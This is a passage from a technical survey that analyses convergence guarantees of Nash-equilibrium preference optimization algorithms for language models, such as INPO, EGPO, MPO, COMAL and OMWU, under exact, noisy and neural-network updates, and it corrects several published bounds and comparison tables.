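B is the assumed limit on |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| that also appears in their theorem about the average policy. It appears here because their proof starts each step from π_t instead of the mixture. This adds the penalty term β·log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) to the gradient, and the overshoot depends on the square of the largest gradient entry. If a policy could make some response e^1000 times rarer than the reference policy does, this entry would be huge. In Nash-MD, the gradient contains only win rates, which never exceed 1.

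Zhou and colleagues object that the INPO paper does not verify this assumption, and that verifying or achieving it is not straightforward. For the theorem as stated, with exact tabular updates, the assumption is easy to verify. As the analysis of the average policy showed, a policy that starts at π_ref and takes steps of at most 1/β never shifts the log-odds of two responses by more than 1/β. The step sizes in Theorem 4 stay within that limit from the first step, so B can be set to 1/β. This makes C equal to 1 whenever β ≤ 1, and the bound becomes 32/(β²(T+1)). The objection still applies to neural networks, because one gradient step can change the probabilities of responses that nobody sampled, and the proof does not limit the size of that change.

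*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg et al., 2024) extends the same update to conversations. Its algorithm, MTPO, trains a model that takes H turns in conversation with a user or another environment, and a judge compares only the finished conversations. A reply that looks poor in isolation, such as a clarifying question, can therefore get credit if the conversation ends well. At each turn, MTPO replaces the win rate P(y ≻ π_t) with Q, the expected win rate of the finished conversation if the model gives reply y now and then continues with π_t, minus the penalties incurred along the way. The opponent's conversation always starts from the beginning, so the conversations that follow a reply are compared with the full range the current policy produces, including ones that took a different course earlier.

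The proof bounds the error separately at each turn and then averages over the conversations that π* would produce. The divergence between two policies over whole conversations equals the expected sum of their divergences at each turn, so the contraction survives the averaging. The remaining terms add up to the difference between the payoffs of π_t and π* against π_t, which is never positive. With the same shrinking steps, Shani and colleagues obtain

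KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 32H·Q_max²/(β²(T+1)), with Q_max ≤ max(4βH·log(1/μ_min), 1)

where μ_min is the smallest nonzero probability that the reference policy gives to any reply. When the first entry of the maximum is the larger one, β cancels and the bound is 512·H³·log²(1/μ_min)/(T+1). Longer replies have smaller probabilities, so log(1/μ_min) grows roughly in proportion to the length of a reply and the bound grows with its square. Munos and colleagues point to this dependence as a disadvantage compared with Nash-MD.

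With a single turn, however, MTPO and INPO make the same update. The log-odds argument applies to both, so neither B nor μ_min fundamentally limits how fast this update converges. With several turns the argument needs more care, because Q also includes the penalties from later turns.

### Magnetic mirror descent and a linear rate

A stronger theorem for the same update predates all of these language-model papers. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied it for two-player zero-sum games such as poker, and called it magnetic mirror descent. The "magnet" is the reference policy. They write the update with two separate penalties, one for leaving the magnet and one for leaving the current policy:

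π_{t+1} = arg max over π of Σ_y π(y)·P(y ≻ π_t) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/s)·KL(π ‖ π_t)

They also show that this is ordinary mirror descent on the regularized game with a different step size. Setting η = s/(1+sβ) turns their formula into the update at the start of this section. In that convention, their theorem for the preference game reads

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1−ηβ)^T·KL(π* ‖ π_0), for η ≤ 4β/(1+4β²)

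Convergence is linear with a constant step size, and the error goes to zero. The general condition on the step size is s ≤ β/L², where L is the largest absolute payoff. Subtracting 1/2 from every win rate leaves the game unchanged and makes L at most 1/2, which gives the limit above. The condition does not depend on the number of possible responses.

The floor disappears because the overshoot shrinks as the policy settles. Let a be the L1 distance between π_t and π_{t+1}, and b the L1 distance between π_{t+1} and π*. If the update used win rates against π_{t+1} itself, the sideways property would rule out any outward push from the game. The update uses win rates against π_t instead, and these differ by at most a/2, so the outward push is at most η·a·b/2. Two negative terms offset it. The penalty for moving has size at least (1−ηβ)·a²/2, and the pull of the magnet has size at least ηβ·b²/2.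 Together they outweigh the push exactly when η satisfies the condition. The INPO proof instead bounds the overshoot by its largest possible size at every step, which leaves a constant term that only shrinking step sizes can remove.

So with exact updates, INPO and single-turn MTPO already have a linear rate if they use a small constant step size instead of the published schedule. Papers on language models tend to leave this out. For example, Zhou and colleagues' comparison of algorithms lists online mirror descent as having a guarantee only for its average policy, with a rate of 1/T, which is too pessimistic for the regularized game.

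The limit on the step size is the main weakness. With η of order β, each update shrinks the divergence by a fraction of about 4β², so halving β quadruples the number of updates needed. Better analysis could improve the constant but not the dependence on β, because in rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference policy and a small β, any η above about 24β moves a nearly uniform policy further from uniform.

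Sokota and colleagues tested the method on four payoff matrices taken from a variant of the board game Diplomacy, the largest with 50 options per player. The divergence from the regularized equilibrium fell exponentially, as the theorem predicts. *NashDreamer* (2026) applies the method to games with hidden information. It notes that with a fixed magnet, the method converges to the regularized equilibrium, and the policy stays exploitable in the original game however long training continues. Magnetic preference optimization (MPO), a later algorithm for language models, moves the magnet during training to avoid this.

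### EGPO and the extragradient step

EGPO changes the opponent in a different way. Each update begins with a trial step, which is the ordinary mirror descent update:

π̂(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η·P(y ≻ π_t))

The algorithm then goes back to π_t and repeats the step, this time with win rates against the trial policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η·P(y ≻ π̂))

If paper is about to become common, the trial step reveals it, and the actual step already gives scissors credit for beating paper. Optimization researchers call this an extragradient method. Zhou and colleagues adapted it from an algorithm by Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) for regularized zero-sum games. Because the preference game is symmetric, they could train one policy instead of two.

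With exact win rates, their Theorem 1 gives

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ (1−ηβ)^T·KL(π* ‖ π_0), for η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1)

The same paper extends the result to noisy win rates and to the original game. It also bounds the regularized duality gap by (2|Y|²/β + 4/η)·(1−ηβ)^T·KL(π* ‖ π_0). The factor |Y|² adds only about 2·log|Y|/(ηβ) updates, because the error shrinks exponentially.

The condition on η weakens the guarantee more, because it ties the step size to the number of possible responses. The guaranteed progress per update is therefore at most β/(β + 2|Y| + 1). This guarantee is better than the one for magnetic mirror descent only if 2|Y| + 1 is less than 1/(4β), which no game satisfies when β = 0.1 and only games with at most 11 responses satisfy when β = 0.01.

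With exact win rates, though, the condition is much stricter than it needs to be. Combining the formula for π_{t+1} with the equation for π* gives an identity:

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) = (1−ηβ)·KL(π* ‖ π_t) + KL(π̂ ‖ π_{t+1}) − (1−ηβ)·KL(π̂ ‖ π_t) − ηβ·KL(π̂ ‖ π*)

The game's own contribution vanishes by the sideways property, which applies exactly when the win rates are those against π̂. Only the second term on the right can slow the contraction. It is small because π̂ and π_{t+1} come from the same formula and differ only in their opponents, π_t and π̂. If the L1 distance between those opponents is a, each response's win rate differs by at most a/2 between them, so the second term is at most η²a²/8. By Pinsker's inequality, the third term subtracts at least (1−ηβ)·a²/2. This is enough to offset the second term whenever η²/4 ≤ 1−ηβ, which holds for every η up to 1/(1+β).

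EGPO therefore has the same linear rate with step sizes close to 1, for any number of responses. This also shows what the extra step achieves. The step size no longer has to shrink with β, so the number of updates grows like 1/β and not 1/β². The table below gives the number of updates after which each result guarantees a tenfold fall in KL divergence, using the largest step size it allows:

| Result | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
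|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent, any number of responses | 59 | 5,758 |
| EGPO as published, 3 responses | 163 | 1,613 |
| EGPO as published, 1,000 responses | about 46,100 | about 461,000 |
| EGPO with η = 1/(1+β), any number of responses | 25 | 232 |

Each EGPO update needs win rates against two policies, so a fair comparison with magnetic mirror descent doubles EGPO's number of updates. With this adjustment, EGPO has a slight advantage at β = 0.1 and needs about a twelfth as many evaluations at β = 0.01.

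The table below compares the published theorems, with every step size in the same convention and D₀ = KL(π* ‖ π_0). Each bound assumes exact win rates and a tabular policy.

| Algorithm | Bound on KL(π* ‖ π_T) | Step-size rule | Further assumptions or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD (Munos and colleagues) | 8/(β²(T+1)) | η_t = 2/(β(t+2)) | None; the opponent is the exact geometric mixture |
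| Nash-MD, constant step | (1−ηβ)^T·D₀ + 2η/β | η ≤ 1/β | None; the bound has a floor of 2η/β |
| INPO (Zhang and colleagues) | 32·max(Bβ, 1)²/(β²(T+1)) | η_t = 2/(β(t+2)) | Log-ratios to π_ref stay within B; exact updates from π_ref guarantee B = 1/β |
| MTPO (Shani and colleagues) | 32H·Q_max²/(β²(T+1)) | η_t = 2/(β(t+2)) | Exact Q at every turn; Q_max can grow with H and log(1/μ_min) |
| Magnetic mirror descent (Sokota and colleagues) | (1−ηβ)^T·D₀ | η ≤ 4β/(1+4β²) | π* gives every allowed response positive probability, which always holds here |
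| EGPO (Zhou and colleagues) | (1−ηβ)^T·D₀ | η ≤ 1/(β + 2\|Y\| + 1) | Finite number of responses; η ≤ 1/(1+β) also suffices |

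## Theorems about the last policy in the original game

The previous section's bounds on the last policy all concern the regularized Nash policy, written π_β from here on so that π* can stand for a Nash policy of the original game. In the original game, some opponent usually beats π_β more than half the time. The gap between that opponent's win rate and one half depends on β and the reference policy, and there are three known ways to close it.

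### What the penalty costs

The cost follows from the equation π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π_β)/β). Take logarithms and subtract the average over π_β. This gives the exact margin of every response:

P(y ≻ π_β) − 1/2 = β·[log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) − KL(π_β ‖ π_ref)]

The best opponent therefore always plays the response y whose log-probability rose the most relative to the reference policy. Probabilities are at most 1 and the KL divergence is at least 0, so

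gap(π_β) ≤ 2β·log(1/π_ref(y))

For a uniform reference policy, the right side is 2β·log|Y|. In the lopsided rock-paper-scissors example with β = 0.1, the probability of paper rises from 20% to 38.4%. The exact formula gives the gap of 0.104 found earlier, while the bound is 0.32.

The bias does not require cyclic preferences. Suppose there are two responses, y₁ beats y₂ 60% of the time, and the reference policy plays y₁ with probability 0.01. The original Nash policy always plays y₁. Against any policy, y₁'s win rate is 10 percentage points higher than y₂'s, so the regularized Nash policy multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 99 by exp(0.1/β):

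| β | Probability of y₁ | Gap, original game |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.0% | 0.198 |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.195 |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 0.186 |
| 0.02 | 60.0% | 0.080 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 0.001 |

At β = 0.1, an algorithm that converges perfectly removes less than 2% of the gap. The two responses become equally likely at β = 0.1/log 99, or about 0.022. The same arithmetic applies if y₁ and y₂ are two kinds of answer, as long as answers of the same kind have the same win rates. If the reference model gives the better kind once in a million attempts, that kind becomes the more common one only when β is below about 0.007.

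### Choosing a small penalty in advance

The simplest remedy is to pick a target gap ε and make β small enough to meet it. Zhou and colleagues do this for the extragradient update in Theorem 2 of the EGPO paper. They start from a uniform policy, which is also the reference policy, and set β = ε/(4·log|Y|). By the bound above, the bias is then at most ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for the optimization error. With exact win rates, the last policy has a gap of at most ε in the original game after on the order of 1/(ηε) updates, up to logarithmic factors.

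Their summary table shortens this to 1/ε. But the theorem also requires η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), so the number of updates grows in proportion to the number of responses. As the previous section showed, EGPO keeps its linear rate with η = 1/(1+β), which removes the factor of |Y|. The table below shows how many updates guarantee a gap of 0.1 with 1,000 responses and a uniform start. For the last-policy results, β is 0.0036, and Pinsker's inequality converts the remaining KL divergence into a gap.

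| Method | Policy | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| EGPO, published step size | Last | about 4.8 million |
| Mirror descent on the regularized game | Last | about 164,000 |
| EGPO with η = 1/(1+β) | Last | about 2,400 |
| Multiplicative weights, no penalty | Average | 1,382 |
| ONPO, corrected bound | Average | 287 |

So the guarantee for a single deployable policy costs more than the guarantee for a mixture, even with the better step size.

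Zhou and colleagues describe EGPO as the only algorithm with a finite-time guarantee for the last policy in the original game. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) point out in *COMAL* that ordinary mirror descent also has such a guarantee. Mirror descent needs on the order of 1/ε² updates, again with β proportional to ε.

The uniform reference policy is the harder condition to meet. For responses of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, log|Y| is about 2,300, and a target gap of 0.1 requires β of about 0.00001. A uniform policy over such sequences also produces gibberish. If the reference policy is an instruction-tuned model instead, log|Y| is replaced by log(1/π_ref(y)) for the best opponent's response, which nobody knows in advance. With such a small β, the penalty also does little to keep the policy close to a model that developers already trust.

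### Moving the reference policy

The second remedy keeps β moderate and changes the reference policy instead. It solves the regularized game, makes the resulting Nash policy the new reference policy, and repeats. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) developed this idea as MPO in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, and Liu and colleagues independently developed it as COMAL. Both methods derive from the proximal point method in optimization.

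In the two-response example with β = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of y₁ by e. The probability of y₁ is 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. In lopsided rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1, the gaps in the first three rounds are about 0.104, 0.047 and 0.008.

To see why this works when multiplicative weights fails, write π_n for the policy after round n:

π_{n+1}(y) ∝ π_n(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π_{n+1})/β)

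This is multiplicative weights with a step size of 1/β, except that the win rates are those against the new policy and not the old one. Averaging the logarithm of this equation over π* and over π_{n+1}, and subtracting, gives

KL(π* ‖ π_n) − KL(π* ‖ π_{n+1}) = KL(π_{n+1} ‖ π_n) + (P(π* ≻ π_{n+1}) − 1/2)/β

Neither term on the right can be negative, because π* never loses on average. So no round moves the policy further from any Nash policy of the original game, whatever the value of β. The moves also shrink to zero, because their KL divergences add up to at most KL(π* ‖ π_0).

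Theorem 1 of *COMAL* uses this to prove that the last policy converges. It assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the initial policy can produce. Liu and colleagues call this assumption mild, but it fails in the two-response example, where the only Nash policy never plays y₂.

Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their Theorem 3.4 without the assumption, but their proof has a gap. It relies on strict progress at every non-Nash policy, and progress can stop at a policy that gives some response zero probability. The conclusion is still correct if the initial policy gives every response positive probability. A 1956 theorem by Tucker guarantees a Nash policy π* that strictly beats every response outside its support. The last term of the identity has a finite sum over all rounds, so the probabilities of the responses outside the support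 must converge to zero. The probabilities of the other responses stay bounded away from zero, and the same identity then shows that the policies converge to a single limit. If a response outside the support of π* beat this limit, its probability would eventually grow in every round and could not converge to zero. The limit is therefore a Nash policy.

These results assume that each round solves its regularized game exactly, which takes infinitely many updates. In practice, MPO moves the reference policy after a fixed number of updates. The proof of Theorem 3.7 lets that number go to infinity, although the theorem appears to cover a fixed number. The theorem cannot hold for every fixed number. If the reference policy moves after every update, the penalty for leaving it affects only the step size, and MPO becomes multiplicative weights, which spirals outwards in rock-paper-scissors.

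Liu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that the last policy still converges when rounds are solved inexactly, provided the KL error in round t is at most c²/(9t⁴), where c depends on the game and the initial policy. They do not give a convergence rate in terms of rounds. The constant c is also very small. In lopsided rock-paper-scissors, the first round's error may be at most about 2×10⁻²⁰ nats. EGPO converges linearly on the regularized game, so it reaches that accuracy in about 450 updates at β = 0.1. For 1,000 responses, however, c is smaller than e^(−6,000,000), and the required number of updates grows with log(1/c). Much larger errors probably still allow convergence, but the theorem does not cover them.

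### Optimistic updates without a penalty

The third remedy drops the penalty. Chen and colleagues study optimistic multiplicative weights (OMWU), which has the same update as ONPO, including the prediction step, when win rates are exact.

The effect is easiest to see close to the uniform policy in rock-paper-scissors. Ordinary multiplicative weights multiplies the KL divergence by 1 + η²/12 per update. A linear approximation to the optimistic version gives a factor of

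(1 + √(1 − η²/3))/2

which is about 1 − η²/12 for small η. The prediction thus turns the outward drift into an inward one of nearly the same size. At a step size just below 1, the divergence falls by about 9% per update, and 24 updates reduce it tenfold.

Let L be the largest margin between any two responses, so L is at most 1/2. Chen and colleagues' theorem applies to any game in which some Nash policy gives every response positive probability, provided that ηL < 1/2. After a burn-in phase, KL(π* ‖ π_t) falls exponentially in the original game, where π* is the Nash policy closest to the initial policy in KL divergence. If the initial policy is uniform, π* is the Nash policy with the highest entropy.

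The guaranteed rate is of order η²·p³·C², where p is the smallest probability in π* and C is the smallest possible ratio of the largest margin to the L1 distance from equilibrium. C therefore measures how clearly the margins show that a policy is away from equilibrium. The polynomial dependence on p is a large improvement on an earlier theorem by Wei and colleagues (2020), whose rate shrinks exponentially in log|Y|/p, but the guarantee is still far from practical. With 1,000 responses, p is at most 0.001, so p³ is at most one billionth. In the same example, the bound on the burn-in phase contains a factor of |Y|²/p⁶, which is at least 10²⁴. According to the paper, neither part of the analysis is tight.

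### How restrictive full support is

Chen and colleagues call the existence of a full-support Nash policy a natural assumption. They prove a strong consequence of it as a lemma: every response must tie with every Nash policy, as in rock-paper-scissors.

A single bad response breaks this assumption. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option that lost to each of the other three 51% of the time, that option would win less than half the time against any policy that plays rock, paper or scissors, so no Nash policy would include it. A language model can always produce such a response, for example an empty reply or random characters. A response that beats all others also breaks the assumption, as in the two-response example.

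Even without clear winners or losers, full support is rare. Suppose each margin is drawn independently from a continuous distribution that is symmetric around zero. With an even number of responses, the margin matrix is almost surely invertible, so no policy ties with every response. With an odd number n, exactly one direction makes all margins zero. Full support requires its entries to all have the same sign, which happens with probability 2^(1−n), or one in four for three responses and one in 1,024 for eleven. Human preferences are not random in this way, but nothing suggests that they make full support over the whole space of texts likely.

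The theorem by Wei and colleagues requires a unique Nash policy instead, and Zhang and colleagues use it for ONPO. Their Theorem 3 states that with η ≤ 1/8 and a unique Nash policy, the KL divergence from π* to the last policy is of order K^(−t) for some constant K > 1. The Nash policy is unique for almost all random margins and in the two-response example. Chen and colleagues object that preference games typically have infinitely many Nash policies, and exact copies of a response do create them. The theorem still applies if merging the copies leaves a game with a unique Nash policy, because copies have identical win rates and OMWU therefore never changes their relative odds.

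Uniqueness therefore seems the more realistic condition for text. Its price is the unspecified K, which can be extremely close to 1.

### Why a linear rate can still be arbitrarily slow

Cai and colleagues (2024) proved, as Chen and colleagues summarize it, that the last policy of a broad class of algorithms, including OMWU, can converge arbitrarily slowly, even when each player has only two actions. This is compatible with the linear rate, which holds for each fixed game with constants that depend on the game. For any fixed number of updates, there is still some game in which the last policy remains far from equilibrium after that many updates.

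A small change to rock-paper-scissors shows the effect. Let paper beat rock only 50.1% of the time, while scissors still always beats paper and rock always beats scissors. The Nash policy plays rock and paper 49.95% of the time each and scissors 0.1%, so it has full support and both linear-rate theorems apply. Now run OMWU from a uniform start with η = 0.1. An approximation that treats the updates as continuous gives the following course:

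| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| A few hundred | 87% | 13% | almost 0 | below 0.002 |
| About 19,000 | 50% | 50% | about 10⁻¹⁷⁶ | about 0.001 |
| About 38,000 | 13% | 87% | almost 0, rising | about 0.74 |

At first scissors keeps losing to rock, and the policy soon looks almost perfect. Paper then slowly overtakes rock. Scissors would now beat the policy, but its probability is so small that it takes another 19,000 updates to recover. By then, always playing scissors beats the policy about 87% of the time.

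If paper's advantage over rock is ten times smaller, the collapse comes ten times later and is just as severe. No bound that depends only on the number of updates can rule out such a collapse. Convergence eventually becomes linear, but close to equilibrium each update removes only about 2.5 millionths of the divergence, so a tenfold reduction takes about 920,000 updates.

The delay arises because OMWU adds up all past win rates with equal weight, so scissors has to make up its entire past deficit. A KL penalty multiplies the accumulated sum by 1 − ηβ at every update, which is one reason regularized algorithms have rates that do not depend on the game in this way.

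### Where published comparisons disagree

The comparison tables in this literature disagree with each other on MPO and with the published ONPO paper on ONPO. For MPO in the original game, Zhou and colleagues list convergence without a rate. Chen and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the EGPO paper, list on the order of 1/δ² updates to reach a gap of δ. The abstract of the MPO paper claims a linear rate.

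Each entry corresponds to a different theorem by Wang and colleagues. The linear rate comes from Theorem 3.2, which restates a result of Sokota and colleagues for a fixed reference policy, so it covers only the regularized game. Theorems 3.4 and 3.7 cover the original game but include no rate. The 1/δ² entry probably comes from Theorem F.4 in the appendix, which bounds the gap by a term of order 1/√N after N rounds. That theorem requires a smooth regularizer, and its proof uses squared Euclidean distance. The regularizer behind KL divergence is not smooth near zero probability, so the theorem does not establish this rate for MPO as used on language models, and the correct entry for that algorithm is "asymptotically".

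Both tables list a guarantee for ONPO's average policy only. They cite a preprint from early 2025, but the version Zhang and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 contains the last-policy theorem described above. The table by Chen and colleagues gives ONPO and OMWU different convergence rates, although the two make identical updates when win rates and optimization are exact. They differ in how they train a network, with ONPO minimizing a separate loss in every round and OMWU taking a single gradient step per update.

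The table below lists what each theorem guarantees for the last policy. All of them assume exact win rates and a tabular policy.

| Theorem | Game | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO, Theorem 2 | Original | Gap of at most ε after order 1/(ηε) updates, up to logarithms | Uniform reference policy; β = ε/(4·log\|Y\|); η ≤ 1/(β + 2\|Y\| + 1) |
| MPO, Theorem 3.2 | Regularized | Linear rate | Fixed reference policy; step size limited by β |
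| MPO, Theorems 3.4 and 3.7 | Original | Convergence, no rate | Exact solution of every regularized game |
| MPO, Theorem F.4 | Original | Gap of order 1/√N after N rounds | Smooth regularizer, which excludes KL divergence |
| COMAL, Theorems 1 and 3 | Original | Convergence, no rate | Nash policy with the initial policy's full support; exact or increasingly accurate rounds |
| ONPO, Theorem 3 | Original | Linear rate, constant unspecified | Unique Nash policy; η ≤ 1/8 |
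| OMWU, Theorem 2 | Original | Linear rate after a burn-in phase | Nash policy with full support; ηL < 1/2 |

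## Theorems with noisy updates and neural-network policies

Nearly every bound so far assumes exact win rates, and all of them assume a tabular policy. Language-model training instead uses individual votes and a network that shares its parameters across all prompts. A few theorems drop one or both assumptions.

### Every round is an optimization problem of its own

Most self-play algorithms for language models work in rounds, and in theory each round's policy exactly minimizes a loss. In practice, developers take some gradient steps on that loss and keep the resulting policy. Zhou and colleagues call this nested optimization and object that the errors from leaving each inner optimization unfinished accumulate.

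The error equation for the regularized game shows how. Suppose training misses the exact log-probability of response y by e_t(y) in round t. Then

log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_β(y)) = (1−ηβ)·log(π_t(y)/π_β(y)) + η·[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_β)] + e_t(y) + constant

An error of e in the log-probabilities therefore has the same effect as an error of e/η in the win rates. The penalty multiplies old errors by 1−ηβ each round. If the same error e occurs every round, and its effect on later win rates is ignored, the total error approaches e/(ηβ). Without the penalty, it would grow without limit. With ηβ = 0.01, a repeated error of 0.05 grows to 5, which makes a response about 150 times too common or too rare.

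Because of the form of the loss, unfinished gradient descent tends to produce systematic errors rather than random ones, which would partly cancel.

### INPO's loss needs only single comparisons

For two responses y and y′, INPO compares the new policy's log-odds with those of the reference policy and the current policy:

h_t(π, y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − ηβ·log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) − (1−ηβ)·log(π_t(y)/π_t(y′))

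The exact mirror descent update makes this equal to η·[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)] for every pair. One could train a network to match that target by squared error, but each win rate would take many comparisons to estimate. Proposition 6 of the INPO paper removes the win rates. Zhang and colleagues draw y and y′ from π_t, ask for one vote, and call the winner y_w and the loser y_l. Up to a constant that does not depend on π, the squared-error loss equals the average of

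(h_t(π, y_w, y_l) − η/2)²

To see why, write h_t(π, y, y′) as g(y) − g(y′). Swapping the responses only changes its sign, so both losses contain the same average of h_t². What remains is the term linear in h_t. In the second loss it is −η times the average of g(y_w) − g(y_l), which equals

−η·E[(2P(y ≻ y′) − 1)·(g(y) − g(y′))]

Since y′ comes from π_t, averaging P(y ≻ y′) over y′ gives P(y ≻ π_t). The same holds with y and y′ swapped, so the expression becomes −2η·E[g(y)·(2P(y ≻ π_t) − 1)], which is also the linear term of the first loss.

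This is why both responses have to come from the current policy. If both come from some other policy ρ, the same algebra gives an exact update against ρ. For example, reusing the previous round's comparisons improves π_t against π_{t−1}.

The experiments in the INPO paper depart from this condition. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues sample eight responses, run a tournament of eleven comparisons, and train on the best and the worst, provided the best also wins their direct comparison. Suppose again that y₁ beats y₂ 60% of the time, that the current policy produces both equally often, and that every comparison is a fresh vote. Random pairs give the correct target for the log-odds of y₁, 0.1η. After the tournament, y₁ is the winner in about 84% of the pairs that contain both responses, and the target becomes 0.34η, which makes the step more than three times too large. When there are more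 than two possible responses, the exaggeration differs from pair to pair, so the direction of the update can change too.

Proposition 6 also concerns an average over infinitely many votes. In a real dataset of long texts, almost every response appears only once. A tabular policy would then fit each vote perfectly by setting h_t to η/2 for every pair, even when the true win rate was close to one half, so it would learn nothing about win rates. The sampled loss can work only if the network generalizes across similar responses and so averages their votes, which the tabular assumption rules out. Zhang and colleagues leave a finite-sample analysis to future work.

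### Noise in the win rates

EGPO's main theorem does allow for noise. Zhou and colleagues add an error to each estimated win rate. The error must average zero given the current policy and be sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ², which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance σ². A single vote, recorded as 0 or 1, satisfies this with σ² = 1/4, and averaging n votes divides σ² by n. (The theorem also assumes independent errors across responses, but the proof never uses this.) The result is

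E[KL(π_β ‖ π_T)] ≤ (1−ηβ)^T·KL(π_β ‖ π_0) + 4σ²·log(3|Y|)/β

The bound shrinks at the same rate as without noise, but it no longer goes to zero. Each update removes a fraction ηβ of the error and adds at most 4ησ²·log(3|Y|). These amounts are equal when the error reaches the bound's second term, 4σ²·log(3|Y|)/β.

For a single prompt with eight possible responses, β = 0.1 and one vote per estimate, the floor is about 32 nats. Even the untrained reference policy is never more than 1/(2β) = 5 nats from π_β, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. Averaging 318 votes per estimate lowers the floor to 0.1 nats, which still allows win rates to differ from those of π_β by 22 percentage points. Guaranteeing a difference of at most five points takes about 6,400 votes per estimate.

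The total number of votes is also high. Each update requires estimates for eight responses against two policies, and at 318 votes per estimate that is about 5,100 votes. With the largest step size the theorem allows, reducing the first term tenfold takes about 390 updates, or about 2 million votes.

Much of this cost comes from the proof. It is odd that the floor does not depend on η, since smaller steps average over more votes. In the identity for EGPO's error given earlier, the noise matters on average only through KL(π̂ ‖ π_{t+1}), the divergence between the trial policy and the next one. Hoeffding's lemma bounds this by a term proportional to η². Working it through gives a floor of

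8ησ²·log(3|Y|)/β

for every η up to 1/(1+β). In the example, the floor at the published step size drops from 32 nats to 3.7, and 38 votes per estimate do the work of 318. Shrinking the steps during training removes the floor altogether.

Nash-MD does better still, although Zhou and colleagues' comparison table lists the effect of noise on it as "not provided". Its proof uses only the facts that the win rates lie between 0 and 1 and that they enter the main term linearly. A single vote against an opponent drawn from the mixture m_t also lies between 0 and 1, and its error averages to zero in the linear term. The published bound of 8/(β²(T+1)) therefore holds in expectation, with no floor, when each update uses one fresh vote per response. In the example, the bound reaches 0.1 nats after about 8,000 updates, or 64,000 votes.

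So noise alone is not a serious obstacle to convergence. But all these results require a vote on every possible response at every update, which is harder to satisfy.

### One gradient step instead of an inner loop

Zhou and colleagues avoid nested optimization by rewriting the update as a single gradient step. They start from identity preference optimization (IPO), an earlier method that fits a policy's log-odds to preferences by squared error. Their generalized loss is

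E over (y, y′) from ρ of [log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) − (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ))/β]²

The step adjusts the odds between two responses, y and y′, drawn from ρ, and the opponent is drawn from μ. The method is called online IPO when ρ, μ or both are the current policy. As in INPO, votes can replace the win rates. Here, the votes compare both y and y′ with a third response drawn from μ.

For a tabular policy that stores one score per response, the choice of ρ determines how fast each score moves. If ρ is uniform over all pairs (y, y′), every score moves at the same rate, and one gradient step with learning rate ηβ|Y|/4 is exactly a mirror descent update. EGPO takes two such steps per update. If y and y′ instead come from the current policy, each score moves at a rate proportional to its response's probability.

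| Pair y, y′ | Opponent | One gradient step on a tabular policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Current policy | Mirror descent, the exact update of INPO |
| Uniform | Geometric mixture with π_ref | Nash-MD |
| Uniform | Trial policy | Second step of EGPO |
| Current policy | Current policy | Ordinary policy gradient |

The difference is large for rare responses. Suppose y₁ is the better of two responses. With pairs from the current policy, its log-odds rise about 25 times more slowly when its probability is 1% than when it is 50%, and 250,000 times more slowly when it is one in a million. With uniform pairs, they rise at the same speed at all three probabilities.

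This also causes the systematic errors in nested optimization. INPO draws its pairs from π_t, so the first gradient steps mostly correct common responses, even though the exact minimizer of its loss corrects rare ones as well.

For text, uniform sampling produces only gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues approximate it by sampling from the current policy at temperature 2, restricted to the ten most likely next tokens. At that temperature, odds of 99 to 1 between two tokens become about 10 to 1. The resulting distribution is closer to uniform, but it still depends on the policy, and tokens outside the top ten never appear. The equivalence with EGPO does not hold for this version.

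Even where uniform sampling is possible, it makes the noise worse. Each pair gives information about only two of the |Y| responses, so the step for a response must be about |Y|/2 times larger on the rare occasions when it appears. The variance of the implied win-rate estimates is then of order |Y| instead of 1/4.

### Self-play policy gradient

The alternative is to analyse the method in the last row of the table as it is. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this method self-play policy gradient and prove that it converges with general parameterized policies in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

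Each update samples prompts, two responses y and y′ per prompt from the current policy, and one vote p, which is 1 if y wins and 0 otherwise. It then computes

A = 1/2 − p + β·[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))]

clips A to lie between −M and M, and moves the parameters against the batch average of A times the gradient of log π(y) − log π(y′). If y wins, A is usually negative, so the step raises the odds of y. If y is already much more likely relative to y′ than under the reference policy, the second part of A pushes back. Apart from the clipping and a constant factor, this is the gradient of the online IPO loss for a single vote. Earlier work had shown that online IPO converges to the Nash policy but, as Tiapkin and colleagues note, gave no rate.

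Neural networks make the objective non-convex in the parameters, so gradient descent could get stuck anywhere. The theorem rules this out with five assumptions:

- A1. A small change in the parameters causes at most a proportional change in the policy. The constant is G, with the policy's change measured in L1 distance.
- A2. For a fixed opponent, the gradient of the objective changes smoothly as the parameters change. The constant is L.
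- A3. The gradient is small only where the policy is nearly optimal. Precisely, its squared length plus an error ε_PL is at least 2m times the suboptimality, which is half the regularized duality gap. Optimization researchers call this an approximate Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. The error ε_PL covers policies that the network cannot represent.
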